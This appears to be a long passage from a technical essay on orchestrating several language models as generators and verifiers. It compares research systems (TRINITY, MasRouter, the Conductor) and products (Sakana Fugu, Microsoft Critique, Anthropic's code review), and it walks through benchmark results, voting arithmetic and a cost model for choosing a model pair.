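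For the `median` function, a thinker might suggest handling odd and even lengths separately, a worker might forget the even case, and a verifier would then answer "revise". A worker would then fix the code, and a verifier would accept it. That takes all five turns, so the limit allows a plan and one correction.

Seven models and three roles make 21 combinations, but the head has only ten scores, one for each model and one for each role. Because it scores models and roles separately, it can't rank GPT-5 highest as a worker and Claude highest as a verifier at the same point in the transcript. It can still learn to assign them this way over a whole run, because the scores change with the transcript. For example, finished code at the end of the transcript could raise the scores of both Claude and the verifier role.

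The pool had three commercial models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and three open ones (Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen3-32B). Qwen3-32B counted twice because it can answer with or without long reasoning. In most tests, Xu and colleagues limited each reply to 4,096 tokens and set reasoning to a minimum.

### Why an evolutionary search trained it better

Training adjusts fewer than 20,000 parameters, about half in the head and half in one layer of Qwen3-0.6B. It is difficult because a run can take five calls to large models, and the only feedback is whether the final answer was correct, which doesn't show which of the five decisions were good.

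Xu and colleagues first tried REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning that uses the results of many runs to estimate how each number should change. But each number affects the outcome only slightly, and random variation between runs easily hides that effect. After this training, the orchestrator still chose all seven models about equally often.

The evolutionary search, sep-CMA-ES, skips those estimates. In each round it makes about 32 copies of the orchestrator, randomly changes all the numbers in each copy, and tests each copy 16 times. It then averages the best copies, with more weight on the top ones, and starts the next round from that average. Sixteen tests give a rough score, typically off by about 12 percentage points for a copy that is right 60% of the time. But the search only has to rank good copies above bad ones more often than not, and copies that differ in every number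 are easier to tell apart than copies that differ in one.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on programming problems (LiveCodeBench), competition mathematics (MATH500), general knowledge (MMLU) and general reasoning (RLPR).

| Training method | LiveCodeBench | MATH500 | MMLU | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 25.3 | 45.9 | 50.0 | 26.6 |
| Random search | 37.4 | 79.4 | 89.7 | 34.5 |
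| Supervised training | 59.2 | 78.6 | 90.6 | 36.0 |
| Evolutionary search | 61.5 | 88.0 | 91.6 | 40.1 |

REINFORCE scored lower on RLPR than random model selection, which scored 32%, so a better-tuned version might have come closer. The result also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in general, since the same six researchers trained the Conductor with a newer method of that kind and it scored higher than TRINITY.

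Supervised training needs examples of good decisions. To find the best single model for each question, the group asked all seven models about 7,000 questions three times each, which took 147,000 calls. Trying every sequence of models and roles over five turns would have taken more than 80 billion calls. The supervised orchestrator therefore chose one model per question and assigned no roles, but still came within 2.3 points of the full system on LiveCodeBench.

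### What the roles contributed

Xu and colleagues also tested versions of TRINITY with parts removed:

| Version | LiveCodeBench | MATH500 | MMLU | RLPR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 61.46 | 88.00 | 91.56 | 40.72 | 70.44 |
| No thinker | 57.80 | 86.20 | 92.75 | 38.00 | 68.69 |
| No roles | 58.28 | 82.00 | 91.64 | 36.15 | 67.02 |
| All roles, GPT-5 only | 59.54 | 75.66 | 90.74 | 37.87 | 65.95 |
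| All roles, Gemini 2.5 Pro only | 46.51 | 83.05 | 79.41 | 43.00 | 62.99 |
| All roles, Claude Sonnet 4 only | 39.09 | 82.25 | 88.23 | 34.90 | 61.12 |

Removing the roles lowered the average score by 3.4 points. The loss was largest in mathematics, and the MMLU score did not fall, which fits the earlier evidence that checking helps more with reasoning than with recall. Limiting the system to GPT-5 lowered the average by 4.5 points, so the choice of model mattered somewhat more than the choice of role.

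The verifier's contribution to TRINITY is unknown, and could be small, because no version removes only the verifier. The closest comparison is between "no thinker" and "no roles", which scores 1.7 points lower, but a run without roles also loses the worker's prompt and the verdict that would have ended it early. Most of the drop comes from mathematics, and the score on LiveCodeBench rose slightly.

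*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) reports what each model scores with one ordinary answer under the same limits on length and reasoning. GPT-5 averaged 63.7, Gemini 64.1 and Claude 61.0. Compared with these scores, playing all three roles raised GPT-5's average by about 2 points, left Claude's unchanged, and lowered Gemini's by about 1 point because of a large drop on MMLU. The two studies seem to have used different numbers of MMLU questions, so small differences mean little. Still, a single model that plans, writes and checks gained far less than a mixed team, much as Lu and colleagues found for self-verification.

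Xu and colleagues report how often TRINITY called each model on each benchmark, but not in which role. On LiveCodeBench, the trained orchestrator used only the three commercial models, but the figures don't show whether it learned to have one vendor's model check another's.

The limits on reasoning probably helped TRINITY, since models that reason less also check less of their own work. TRINITY led GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench by 4 points with the limits and by 2.4 points without them (86.2% to 83.8%). With only two turns, it scored 82.3%, less than GPT-5 alone. The 86.2% was a record when Xu and colleagues published it, but by June 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 88.5% by itself on a larger set of LiveCodeBench problems.

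### MasRouter plans the team in advance

Ten months before TRINITY, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MasRouter*, trained an orchestrator that plans the whole team before any model starts work. It first picks a way of working together, such as a debate or a chain in which each model builds on the last. It then estimates how hard the request is and sets the number of agents, up to six. Next it fills the roles one at a time from a list of 26, so that a tester can follow a programmer, and finally it picks the models. Training maximizes

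probability of a correct answer − *λ* × cost

where the builder sets *λ*. Raising it from 5 to 25 made the system about 18% cheaper and about 1.3 points less accurate on HumanEval. TRINITY's training has no such term, so an extra call that helps once in a thousand runs still counts as an improvement.

MasRouter picks models with a formula that uses the average of all the roles on the team, so every agent gets the same probabilities. It can learn that a team with a programmer and a tester needs strong coding models, but not that one of those models is better at testing.

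To see how much each decision mattered, the group replaced it with a random one:

| Decision made at random | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 75.4% |
| Way of working together | 93.8% | 72.8% |
| Roles | 94.7% | 73.0% |
| Models | 93.4% | 71.1% |

Choosing models at random lowered scores the most on both benchmarks, as keeping the model fixed did in TRINITY. Assigning roles at random is a harsher test than removing them, since a mathematics problem might go to an unsuitable specialist, yet it lowered scores by only 0.8 and 2.4 points. The models were small ones from 2024, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

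### The Conductor writes its own instructions

Unlike TRINITY, which has three roles with fixed prompts, the Conductor has no list of roles. This 7-billion-parameter model reads the request and writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step contains an instruction in ordinary language, the number of the model that should carry it out, and an access list of the earlier results that model may see. In one example, the Conductor assigned one model to devise an algorithm for a counting problem and another to implement it in Python with access to the first model's answer.

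Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor with reinforcement learning on 960 problems. A plan earned 0 if software couldn't read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer was correct. The Conductor wrote 64 plans for each problem, and training favored those that did better than the others. Comparing plans for the same problem removes much of the effect of problem difficulty, which may partly explain why reinforcement learning worked here.

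The Conductor was trained without a specific reward for checking. Early on, it wrote sensible instructions but didn't ask for verification. By the end of training it often did, especially on programming problems, where its plans usually had three or four steps. On MMLU, they typically had two or fewer. Using the same pool of models as TRINITY, the Conductor averaged 72.35 on the same four benchmarks, about 2 points higher than TRINITY.

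Nielsen and colleagues report that the best plans on LiveCodeBench had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 work out the approach and GPT-5 write the final code. Early plans that used GPT-5 as a planner did far worse. On several problems from BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, plans failed with GPT-5 as the final validator because it ignored the required format, but succeeded with the much smaller Qwen3-32B or the DeepSeek model in that role.

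These cases don't show that Qwen3-32B is better at finding errors. The output of the last step becomes the answer, so a "final validator" has to return a complete answer and may rewrite it. A model that judges well but formats badly would fail in this role. Nothing checks the validator's version, which is also the problem with verifiers that edit code.

The Conductor also writes the whole plan before any model replies. If the check in step three finds an error, only a step already in the plan can repair it, whereas TRINITY can respond at the next turn. Nielsen and colleagues partly solved this by training a version that can call itself, read the result of its first plan and write another. This raised its score on BigCodeBench from 37.8% to 40.0%. GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly on that benchmark, and in its second plans the Conductor moved work from GPT-5 to Claude and Gemini.

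### What Sakana changed in Fugu

Sakana AI turned the two research systems into products, which its *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes. Fugu, the faster one, is based on TRINITY, and Fugu-Ultra is based on the Conductor.

Fugu's head outputs one score per model and none for roles, so the model it picks works on the request without an assigned role. The company made this change to keep the decision simple and fast, since Fugu is meant to respond about as quickly as a single model.

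Dropping roles also made supervised training practical. Sakana ran every model in the pool several times on a large set of questions and trained Fugu to favor each model in proportion to how well it had done. An evolutionary search then refined Fugu on complete programming tasks in tools such as Claude Code, where some models that reason well were unreliable at editing files or reacting to errors.

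Fugu can still bring in a second model during a long task because it chooses a model at every step. In one task, GPT-5.5 hit a conflict while merging two versions of a program. Fugu then switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which rechecked the earlier work, although no prompt had assigned it the verifier role, and found that neither version contained the rule the program needed.

Fugu-Ultra writes plans of up to five steps, as the Conductor does, and assigns checking through its instructions. It often has GPT-5.5 build and Claude Opus 4.8 look for faults. In one task, GPT-5.5 set up a package server and checked that it was reachable. Claude then listed the risks and discovered that the reply to that check had come from a leftover server process, not the new one. GPT-5.5 used these findings to finish the job.

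The two models can also switch roles. Working on a bug report about the access software Teleport, Claude traced an error through the server code but did not find the cause. GPT-5.5 started over and found the fault in the client, and Claude then fixed it.

Fugu-Ultra encourages such fresh starts by hiding the agents' actions from one another within a plan. An agent sees an earlier agent's result only if the access list includes it. Sakana AI says that without this separation, the first agent to act sets the direction for all the others. The access list can also keep a verifier from seeing a generator's claim that its tests passed. But agents do see the commands from earlier plans in the same conversation, so that they don't have to rediscover the same files.

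All of these examples are successes that the company selected. They show how a second model can catch an error, but not how often Fugu-Ultra's checks help, or whether always using GPT-5.5 as the builder and Claude as the verifier would work as well.

The June 2026 scores allow a rough comparison of the two products. The last column gives the best score among the three main models in the pool.

| Benchmark | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra | Best single model |
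|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | 59.0 | 73.7 | 69.2 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.2 | 82.1 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 60.1 | 58.7 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| MRCRv2 (finding items in long texts) | 86.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

Fugu-Ultra was ahead on seven of the eleven benchmarks and Fugu on three, with one tie. Most of the single-model scores come from the models' own developers, who may have used different software around the model, so differences of a few points from those scores are uncertain. But Fugu scored 59.0 on SWE-Bench Pro, 10 points below Claude, which suggests that it often chose the wrong model there.

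### Learned assignment and hand-written rules

A builder could instead write a rule that sends programming problems to GPT-5 and everything else to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Based on the scores Nielsen and colleagues measured for single answers, this rule would average 68.5 on the four benchmarks, compared with 70.4 for TRINITY and 72.4 for the Conductor. I chose the rule after seeing the scores, which biases the comparison in its favor, though even a small trial would have revealed GPT-5's 17-point lead in programming.

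The learned systems had a larger advantage where a single model's answers were weaker. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, the Conductor solved 67% under the limits on length and reasoning, while the best single model solved 47%. Without the limits, the Conductor solved 93% and the best single model 91%, a difference of less than one problem. Much of what the Conductor adds may therefore be reasoning that a single model could do by itself without the limits.

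None of these studies tested the rule that many builders would try first, in which one strong model always writes and a strong model from another vendor always checks. The fixed teams that Yue and colleagues compared with MasRouter used the same model in every role. These studies therefore leave unmeasured how much learning the assignment adds beyond having a second model.

Prompting a strong model to assign the roles does not work as well as training a model to do it. Xu and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick a model and a role at each turn. They report an average score of 64.14, but the four scores they list average 53.76. The lower figure is probably correct, since 64.14 is also Gemini's average when it gave a single answer to each question. Gemini would then have scored about 10 points lower as an orchestrator than by answering the questions itself.

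On cost, the evidence is mixed. Nielsen and colleagues write that nearly all the competing systems cost more to run than the Conductor, but their own figures show otherwise for MasRouter:

| System | Average score | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MasRouter | 56.9 | 4,970 | 1.3 cents |
| Conductor | 72.4 | 1,820 | 2.4 cents |

The Conductor used far fewer tokens but cost 77% more, presumably because it called more expensive models. MasRouter scored lower than a single answer from GPT-5, perhaps because its training rewards saving money. Yue and colleagues got much better results from MasRouter with their own pool of models, so this comparison by a rival group doesn't show which method is better. A hand-written rule needs no training runs, and its cost is easy to predict. Sakana AI has since added Fugu Max, which weighs performance against cost when it picks models.

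A fixed rule is also the easiest to inspect. The Conductor comes next, because its written plans specify which model should check what, and MasRouter at least names the roles. TRINITY records which model played which role, but the only explanation for its choices is ten numbers. Customers of a commercial product may see none of this. In its launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, Sakana AI describes it as an advantage that selection and verification happen internally and stay out of the customer's code. Fugu does let customers exclude particular models, but a customer who needs proof that one model wrote the code and another approved it would be better off with a fixed rule and a log.

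Adding new models is a problem for every approach. TRINITY's head has one score per model, so each addition requires more training. Nielsen and colleagues trained a version of the Conductor on random subsets of its pool, and it then worked well with only the open models or only the commercial ones. That prepares it for a model's removal, but the test used only models from its training pool. Yue and colleagues added a new model, DeepSeek-V3, to MasRouter without extensive retraining. MasRouter chose it 27% of the time on MATH and 12% on MMLU, where accuracy rose by about 1 point.

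The Decoder reported that Sakana needs about two weeks of training and evaluation to add a leading model. The first update, described in Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu*, raised scores by up to 7.9 points at the same price. Better models in the pool would also have raised the scores of a fixed rule, so retraining doesn't account for the whole gain. A developer can change the model named in a fixed rule within a minute, but still has to measure the new pair's true-accept and false-accept rates.

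### The case for dropping roles

Fugu's design rests on a reasonable argument. In both TRINITY and MasRouter, choosing the right model matters more than choosing the right role. Without roles, the orchestrator has fewer options to learn and training examples become affordable. Strong models also plan and check while they work, so separately telling them to do so may add little except delay. Anthropic similarly found that its evaluator became unnecessary for easier work with Claude Opus 4.6.

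But Kawada and Kellis found that a model told to continue from a draft may adopt errors that it would reject if asked for a verdict. Claude did recheck the merge in Fugu's example, where the conflict was visible. A program that runs without errors but returns the wrong median gives no such signal, and an orchestrator that doesn't assign roles can't ask specifically for a verdict.

Roles also determine which model decides that the work is finished. In TRINITY, the run ends when a verifier accepts the work. In Fugu, whichever model is working at the time decides, and that may be the model that made a mistake. A developer can give the verifier read-only access, as TeamBench does, only if the system identifies which call is the verifier's.

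Fugu-Ultra leads Fugu by almost 15 points on SWE-Bench Pro, but the lead can't be credited to separate checks because the two also differ in their training and in how many models work on a request. A direct test would train TRINITY with and without the verifier role, on the same pool and with the same number of tokens. Until someone runs that test, dropping roles makes most sense for short questions and conversations, where speed matters and the user can spot a bad answer. For long tasks, or ones with actions that are hard to undo, an explicit verdict is worth the extra call if the verifier has been shown to catch that generator's errors.

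## Design choices in working pipelines

A developer who has picked a generator and a verifier must still decide what the verifier returns, when it runs, how many verifiers vote, how much of the budget to spend on verification, and when the system should stop or ask for help. Few controlled experiments cover these choices, and some of the best evidence comes from companies and developers describing their own systems.

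### What the verifier returns

A reviewer that comments on everything does little good if the generator acts on every comment. The AI company Imbue (2026) ran a model reviewer on 15 programming tasks for which another model's solutions had already passed the tests. The reviewer raised issues on eight of them, asking for more tests in six cases and pointing to a real fault or a possible edge case in two. Most of the tasks stayed solved after a model acted on the comments, but Imbue also describes "rare but real" cases where a fix broke working code.

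A critique should therefore come with a separate signal, such as a severity label, of whether the work has to change at all. In Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a commercial product, the reviewing agents label each finding by severity, and the findings neither approve nor block the change. Inside Anthropic, however, a change to the company's coding tool can't be merged while such a finding is open, according to Wang (2026) in *How the Claude Code team does code review*.

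A verdict can also have more than two values. *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for long web searches and scientific questions. Its verifier returns "confirmed", "needs correction" or "incomplete", and lists the facts it could not confirm. A plain "reject" would send back the same message for a wrong answer, which needs replacing, and an incomplete one, which needs more research.

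A rubric, a list of criteria written in advance, keeps the verifier focused on the points that matter. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, reports an internal Anthropic test in which models generated structured files. A separate grader with a rubric raised the success rate by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The test added the grader and the rubric at the same time, so the rubric may account for much of the gain. In the experiment by LeVine and colleagues, one model filled both roles and did far better with a list of requirements than with free criticism.

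### Where the checks go

A check prevents the most failures when it is placed at the step most likely to fail. Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that works through a ledger, one transaction per step, and becomes less accurate as its context fills up. With the numbers they chose, the agent fails about 1% of the time on the first step, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th. A verifier that catches half of all failures would catch one in about 200 runs at the first step and one in about 10 runs at the last.

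Anchan and Sen also propose that a verifier shares fewer of the generator's failures when it checks at a handover between agents, starting with a fresh context, than when it checks inside the generator's own conversation. If so, verification would help most in systems that split work among several agents. They call the idea "plausible and not established" and suggest testing it by running the same verifier prompt in both positions on the same outputs. Song's experiment, in which a fresh session made no significant difference, is mild evidence against the idea. Even if the idea is wrong, checking at a handover can catch an error before it misleads the next agent.

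The builder also has to decide whether new tasks should wait until earlier ones are checked. *ORACLE* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator that sends each task to a cheaper or a more expensive model and learns from the results. It checks finished tasks in the background while new ones start. With 32 tasks running at once, it processed tasks 1.7 times as fast as a version that waited for a whole batch to be finished and checked. It also solved 18 more of the 108 tasks, because results reached the orchestrator sooner and improved its later choices.

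A verifier that runs in the background can't stop a wrong answer from reaching the user, so it is better suited to drafts that someone can withdraw than to actions that are hard to undo.

### How many verifiers vote

The voting rule matters as much as the number of verifiers. Suppose the generator is right 60% of the time, and three verifiers each accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, the rules compare like this:

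| Rule for accepting | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier accepts | 90% | 30% | 82% |
| Any of three accepts | 99.9% | 66% | 70% |
| Majority of three accepts | 97% | 22% | 87% |
| All three accept | 73% | 3% | 98% |

Requiring all three verifiers to accept an answer lets through the fewest wrong answers but rejects 27% of correct ones. It can also save calls, because the orchestrator can stop at the first rejection. Accepting an answer when any one of the three approves it is worse than using a single verifier.

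Voting among judges helps less when they share errors. Anchan and Sen analyze a majority vote among answers, and the same arithmetic applies to verdicts. If each judge is wrong in about 20% of cases, nine independent judges would reach a wrong majority in 2% of cases. Now suppose that all the judges share one verdict in 36% of cases and err independently in the rest. This gives an error correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families with one type of probe. The nine judges then reach a wrong majority in 8.5% of cases, and adding more judges cannot bring that below 7.2% (20% of 36%).

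The limit can be far worse with the same error rate and correlation. Anchan and Sen's formula for the worst case gives 39% here, almost twice the error rate of a single judge. This happens when the errors are concentrated on questions where each judge is wrong slightly more than half the time, because a large vote gets nearly all of those questions wrong. Iyengar's data for MATH-500 show a mild version of this, in which nine calls accept a larger share of wrong answers than one call does. An average correlation is not enough to decide how many judges to use, but the builder can count how often the majority is wrong on a labelled sample with one, three and five judges.

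### Splitting the budget

Money spent on checking is money not spent on writing. Anchan and Sen make this explicit by taking the verifier and one retry out of the generator's budget. If the generator fails with probability *e*, the verifier catches a share *q* of those failures, and a retry fails with probability *r*, then:

failure after checking = *e*(1 − *q*) + *e* × *q* × *r*

Suppose a generator fails 10% of the time when it gets the whole budget, but 14% of the time when a verifier and a retry use part of that budget and leave it less room to reason. If retries are as good as first attempts and the verifier catches half of the failures, the final failure rate is 8%, so the verifier is worth having. If the verifier catches only a fifth of them, the rate is 11.6%, and it would be better to give the generator the whole budget. The verifier has to catch about a third of the failures to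 break even.

Retries can be much worse than first attempts, as they were in Hegde's experiment. If half of the retries fail, the verifier must catch 57% of the failures to break even. The real threshold is higher, because the formula leaves out cases where the verifier causes a correct answer to become wrong.

Deng and colleagues measured a similar trade-off on 200 questions from the web-search benchmark BrowseComp. In the full system, an orchestrator sends out several researchers and verifiers for each part of a question. A cheaper version uses one researcher and no verifier for each part. All roles use the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

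| Version | Correct | Worker runs per question | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.0% | 23.2 | 58 minutes |
| One researcher per part | 89.5% | 6.1 | 28 minutes |

The full system answered five more questions correctly than the reduced version, but used almost four times as many worker runs. The gain could be chance, since 12 questions were answered correctly only by the full system and seven only by the reduced version. The reduced version removes both the verifiers and the extra researchers, so the comparison doesn't show what the verifiers contributed. Still, a builder would want a strong reason to use that many more runs for a difference of this size.

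No single ratio of checking to writing suits every task, as Iyengar's comparison of fixed rules with a measured plan showed.

### When to stop retrying

In late 2026, one change to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, went through more than fifty rounds of automated review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), a software developer writing as paddo reports that Anthropic's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. paddo's own system has no such limit, and its reviews of one large change found refund bugs round after round, some of which may have come from the previous round's fixes.

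Three rounds is a rule of thumb, and a builder can find a better one by using the system's logs to count how many faults each round repaired and how many it introduced. Once a round introduces as many faults as it repairs, further rounds are not useful.

Without a limit, a system can also do a lot of work on a question and still get it wrong. The full version of HTN-Orchestrate averaged 47.5 worker runs on questions it answered incorrectly, compared with 21 on those it answered correctly. Deng and colleagues limit the work in several ways. The orchestrator gets twelve decisions for each part of a question, the planner may discard its plan and start again once, and a question may take at most eight hours, with the last half hour reserved for writing the answer. If the system runs out of time, it reports which requirements it could not confirm.

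It may be worth allowing a pipeline to start again once with a new plan, which is different from repeating the same attempt. The system did this on 35 of the 200 questions and answered 27 of those correctly. Without this option it scored 2.5 points lower, though that difference could again be due to chance.

### When to escalate to tests or a person

An automated test is the best next step when one exists. Osmani recommends three kinds. An *end-to-end test* follows a user through a whole task, such as putting an item in a cart and paying for it. A *differential test* runs the old and new versions of a system on the same inputs and compares the results, which suits migrations. A *property test* specifies a condition that must always hold, and a library generates thousands of inputs to look for one that violates it.

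Property tests don't require a model to work out expected results, which Chen and colleagues found to be a difficulty when models write tests. For `median`, one property is that negating every number in the list negates the median. The faulty function returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and −2 for the negated list, which exposes the fault without anyone having to work out that the correct median is 2.5. The properties still have to be well chosen, since a test that only shuffles the list would miss this fault because the function sorts the list first.

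When tests fail at random, the agent learns to rerun them instead of fixing the code. Slow tests lead the agent to test more changes at once, which makes faults harder to locate.

The check also has to suit the task. Raj and colleagues ran a stream of mixed tasks through a checker for software patches. It marked every customer-service task as a failure because those tasks produce no patch, so the orchestrator learned nothing from them. ORACLE instead compares each new request with five examples for each kind of check and picks the closest kind. It chose the right check for 97% to 99% of new tasks. The table gives the gain in successful tasks over choosing a model at random.

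| Tasks | Patch checker for everything | Check matched to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | +17.9 points | +17.9 points |
| Customer service | −0.2 points | +8.9 points |
| Command-line work | +0.1 points | +9.9 points |

On the mixed stream, matching the checks to the type of task raised accuracy by about 7 points at the same cost, though that cost excludes the checking. The baseline is easy to beat because a patch checker can't judge a customer-service task. ORACLE's checks are test suites and programs that inspect a system's final state, so the result doesn't show that using one model verifier for code and another for prose would help as much.

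A person should review the cases where an error would be serious or is unusually likely. The Claude Code team uses a model to sort changes by risk, as described below. HTN-Orchestrate's logs already record one sign of likely error, which is that the system had to discard its plan and start again. When this happened, 8 of 35 final answers were wrong (23%), compared with 8 of 165 (5%) when it did not. A person who reviewed only the restarted questions would see half of all the errors while reading fewer than a fifth of the answers.

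### Microsoft's Critique

In Critique, part of the Researcher agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, GPT plans the research, searches for sources and writes a draft. Claude then reviews the draft against a rubric, checking whether the sources are reputable, the report fully answers the request, and a precise citation supports every key claim. Claude then writes the improved report itself.

In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post on Microsoft's blog, gauravanand (2026) writes that this process strengthens the report "without turning the reviewer into a second author". But Claude, the reviewer, writes the final version, which makes it close to a second author. The post describes no check on that version, so if Claude removes a well-supported claim or adds a mistaken one, the user receives a report with that error.

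Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks that researchers from Perplexity and several universities published in February 2026. Critique scored 7 points higher (roughly 57 against 50) than Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the benchmark's own paper. The two products use different search tools and prompts, so the comparison doesn't measure what the reviewer adds.

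Compared with Researcher running on a single model, Critique raised the score for breadth and depth by 3.33, for presentation by 3.04 and for factual accuracy by 2.58. The improvement was statistically significant in eight of the ten subject areas, and the "needle in a haystack" tasks were one of the exceptions. GPT-5.2 graded all the reports, and Microsoft ran every task five times.

These figures are good evidence that Critique's reports are better than those from one pass by one model, but not that the reviewer has to come from another company. Microsoft gives no results for GPT reviewing its own draft, for Claude writing and GPT reviewing, or for a single model with the same extra budget. Breadth and presentation improved more than accuracy, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from a second round of editing.

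The March post promised flexibility about which model writes and which reviews, but in early September Microsoft's support page still described only GPT writing and Claude reviewing, and mentioned no way to swap them. Users can choose Council, a related feature in which an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a full report and a third model summarizes where they agree and differ. Council doesn't correct either report, but it shows disagreements that Critique would resolve without showing the user.

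### Anthropic's review of Claude Code

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code, and Claude also does the reviewing. Wang describes the path of a change in roughly this order:

1. Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter, and a second Claude agent reviews the change in a fresh context.
2. Automatic checks run again when the author submits the change, and any failure blocks it.
3. Several agents search for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each reported bug, and the system ranks the ones that survive by severity.
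4. A separate review looks for security problems.
5. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve. Some parts of the code always need a person.
6. The checks run once more on the latest version of the whole program. Anthropic's employees then use the change before customers do, and the team can switch it off or undo it quickly.

The votes in step 3 are on reported bugs, not on the change as a whole, so they can remove false alarms but can't recover a bug that no agent reported. Coverage depends on the parallel search, which will miss any bug that Claude reliably overlooks.

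From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have undone 20% more changes than before. The share is also an incomplete measure of quality because the team can switch off a faulty feature without undoing the change. Newer models may have written better code over the same months. The figures don't show which of the six steps was responsible for the results.

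Anthropic sells a version of the bug search to customers. In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, an engineer credits it with catching a change that would have broken a service's login system. The post also says that the product is designed for depth and costs more than lighter alternatives.

### One developer's log of second-model reviews

paddo argues that Anthropic's process lacks a reviewer from another company, because five Claude voters would share Claude's blind spots. As evidence, paddo went through five weeks of review logs and found 51 reviews in which Codex, Grok or Gemini examined a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of the 51, the second model found at least one serious bug. One was a refund that the program counted twice after a payment service timed out, and Codex and Grok each found it independently. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

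The 29 reviews cover fewer than 29 changes. One large change accounts for 12 of the reviews, and the serious bugs came from about ten changes. Some authors added code between the two reviews, so Claude could not have found some of the bugs. Claude's reviews ran at medium effort, and Claude decided which of the other models' findings were real. paddo points out most of these problems and calls the numbers "a signal, not a benchmark".

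The log's main gap is that it includes no second, fresh Claude review of the same changes. Any second review may find something the first one missed, and Song's experiment did not settle whether a mixed pair of reviewers beats two reviews by the better model. The log is therefore much stronger evidence for adding a second review than for using another company's model to do it.

paddo also reran real past changes, and this is better evidence of blind spots. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. Another fresh attempt by Opus would probably not have helped there. These tests measured how well the models write code, though, and a model may notice a fault in review that it would have made itself. On another change, every model failed.

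One could easily run a fair test by freezing each change after Claude's first review, sending it to a fresh Claude session and to another company's model at similar cost, and having someone who doesn't know the source of each finding decide which are real.

### A procedure for choosing the pair

None of these systems settles which pair of models a particular builder should use, but a small trial can. The steps are:

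1. Collect a few hundred recent tasks in the same mix as the real work, and find the right outcome for each with tests or experts.
2. Have every candidate model do every task.
3. Have every candidate judge every answer, including its own, with the prompts, tools and permissions of the real system and without seeing the right outcome.
4. For each pair, calculate the true-accept rate, the false-accept rate and the verifier gain.
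5. Add the costs, include the option of no verifier, and choose the cheapest arrangement that is accurate enough.
6. Confirm the choice on tasks that played no part in it.

Suppose a builder has 400 labelled tasks and three models. X and Y are strong models from different companies, and Z is small and cheap. The invented results below give the true-accept rate followed by the false-accept rate.

| Generator | Accuracy | X checks | Y checks | Z checks |
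|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 97%, 70% | 92%, 45% | 85%, 75% |
| Y | 85% | 95%, 40% | 96%, 65% | 85%, 70% |
| Z | 75% | 96%, 20% | 94%, 25% | 88%, 60% |

An answer costs $0.30 from X, $0.25 from Y and $0.03 from Z. A verdict costs $0.10, $0.08 and $0.01. The whole trial therefore costs about $460 in model calls, not counting the labels. In the real system, each task gets one attempt, and a person handles whatever the verifier rejects, at $5 a time. A wrong answer that gets through costs $40. The average cost of a task is then:

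writing + checking + share rejected × $5 + share wrong and accepted × $40

| Generator | No verifier | X checks | Y checks | Z checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $4.30 | $3.49 (+2.6) | **$2.82 (+4.8)** | $4.11 (+1.1) |
| Y | $6.25 | $3.41 (+8.1) | $4.66 (+4.3) | $5.32 (+2.3) |
| Z | $10.03 | $3.28 (+18.5) | $3.77 (+16.9) | $6.99 (+6.5) |

The cheapest arrangement uses X as the generator and Y as the verifier, but its verifier gain is only 4.8 percentage points. Using Z as the generator and X as the verifier gives by far the largest gain, but this arrangement starts from many more errors and sends 23% of tasks to a person, compared with 13% for the cheapest one.

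The best choice depends heavily on what an error costs. If a wrong answer costs $5 instead of $40, X without a verifier is cheapest, at $0.80 a task, and it stays cheapest until an error costs about $13. For any generator, a verifier is worth paying for when:

checking + share rejected × cost of a person < share wrong and rejected × cost of an error

Even 400 tasks give only a rough estimate of the verifier's false-accept rate when the generator is good, because X gets only 40 of them wrong. Y's false-accept rate of 45% on those 40 answers could plausibly be from 30% to 60%, which puts the cost of the winning pair between $2.29 and $3.34. The trial clearly rules out using X alone when errors cost $40, but it doesn't clearly show that the winning pair beats Z with X as its verifier. Collecting more of X's wrong answers would help most, and the builder can do this by adding hard tasks, as long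 as the final calculation gives those tasks no more weight than they have in the real work.

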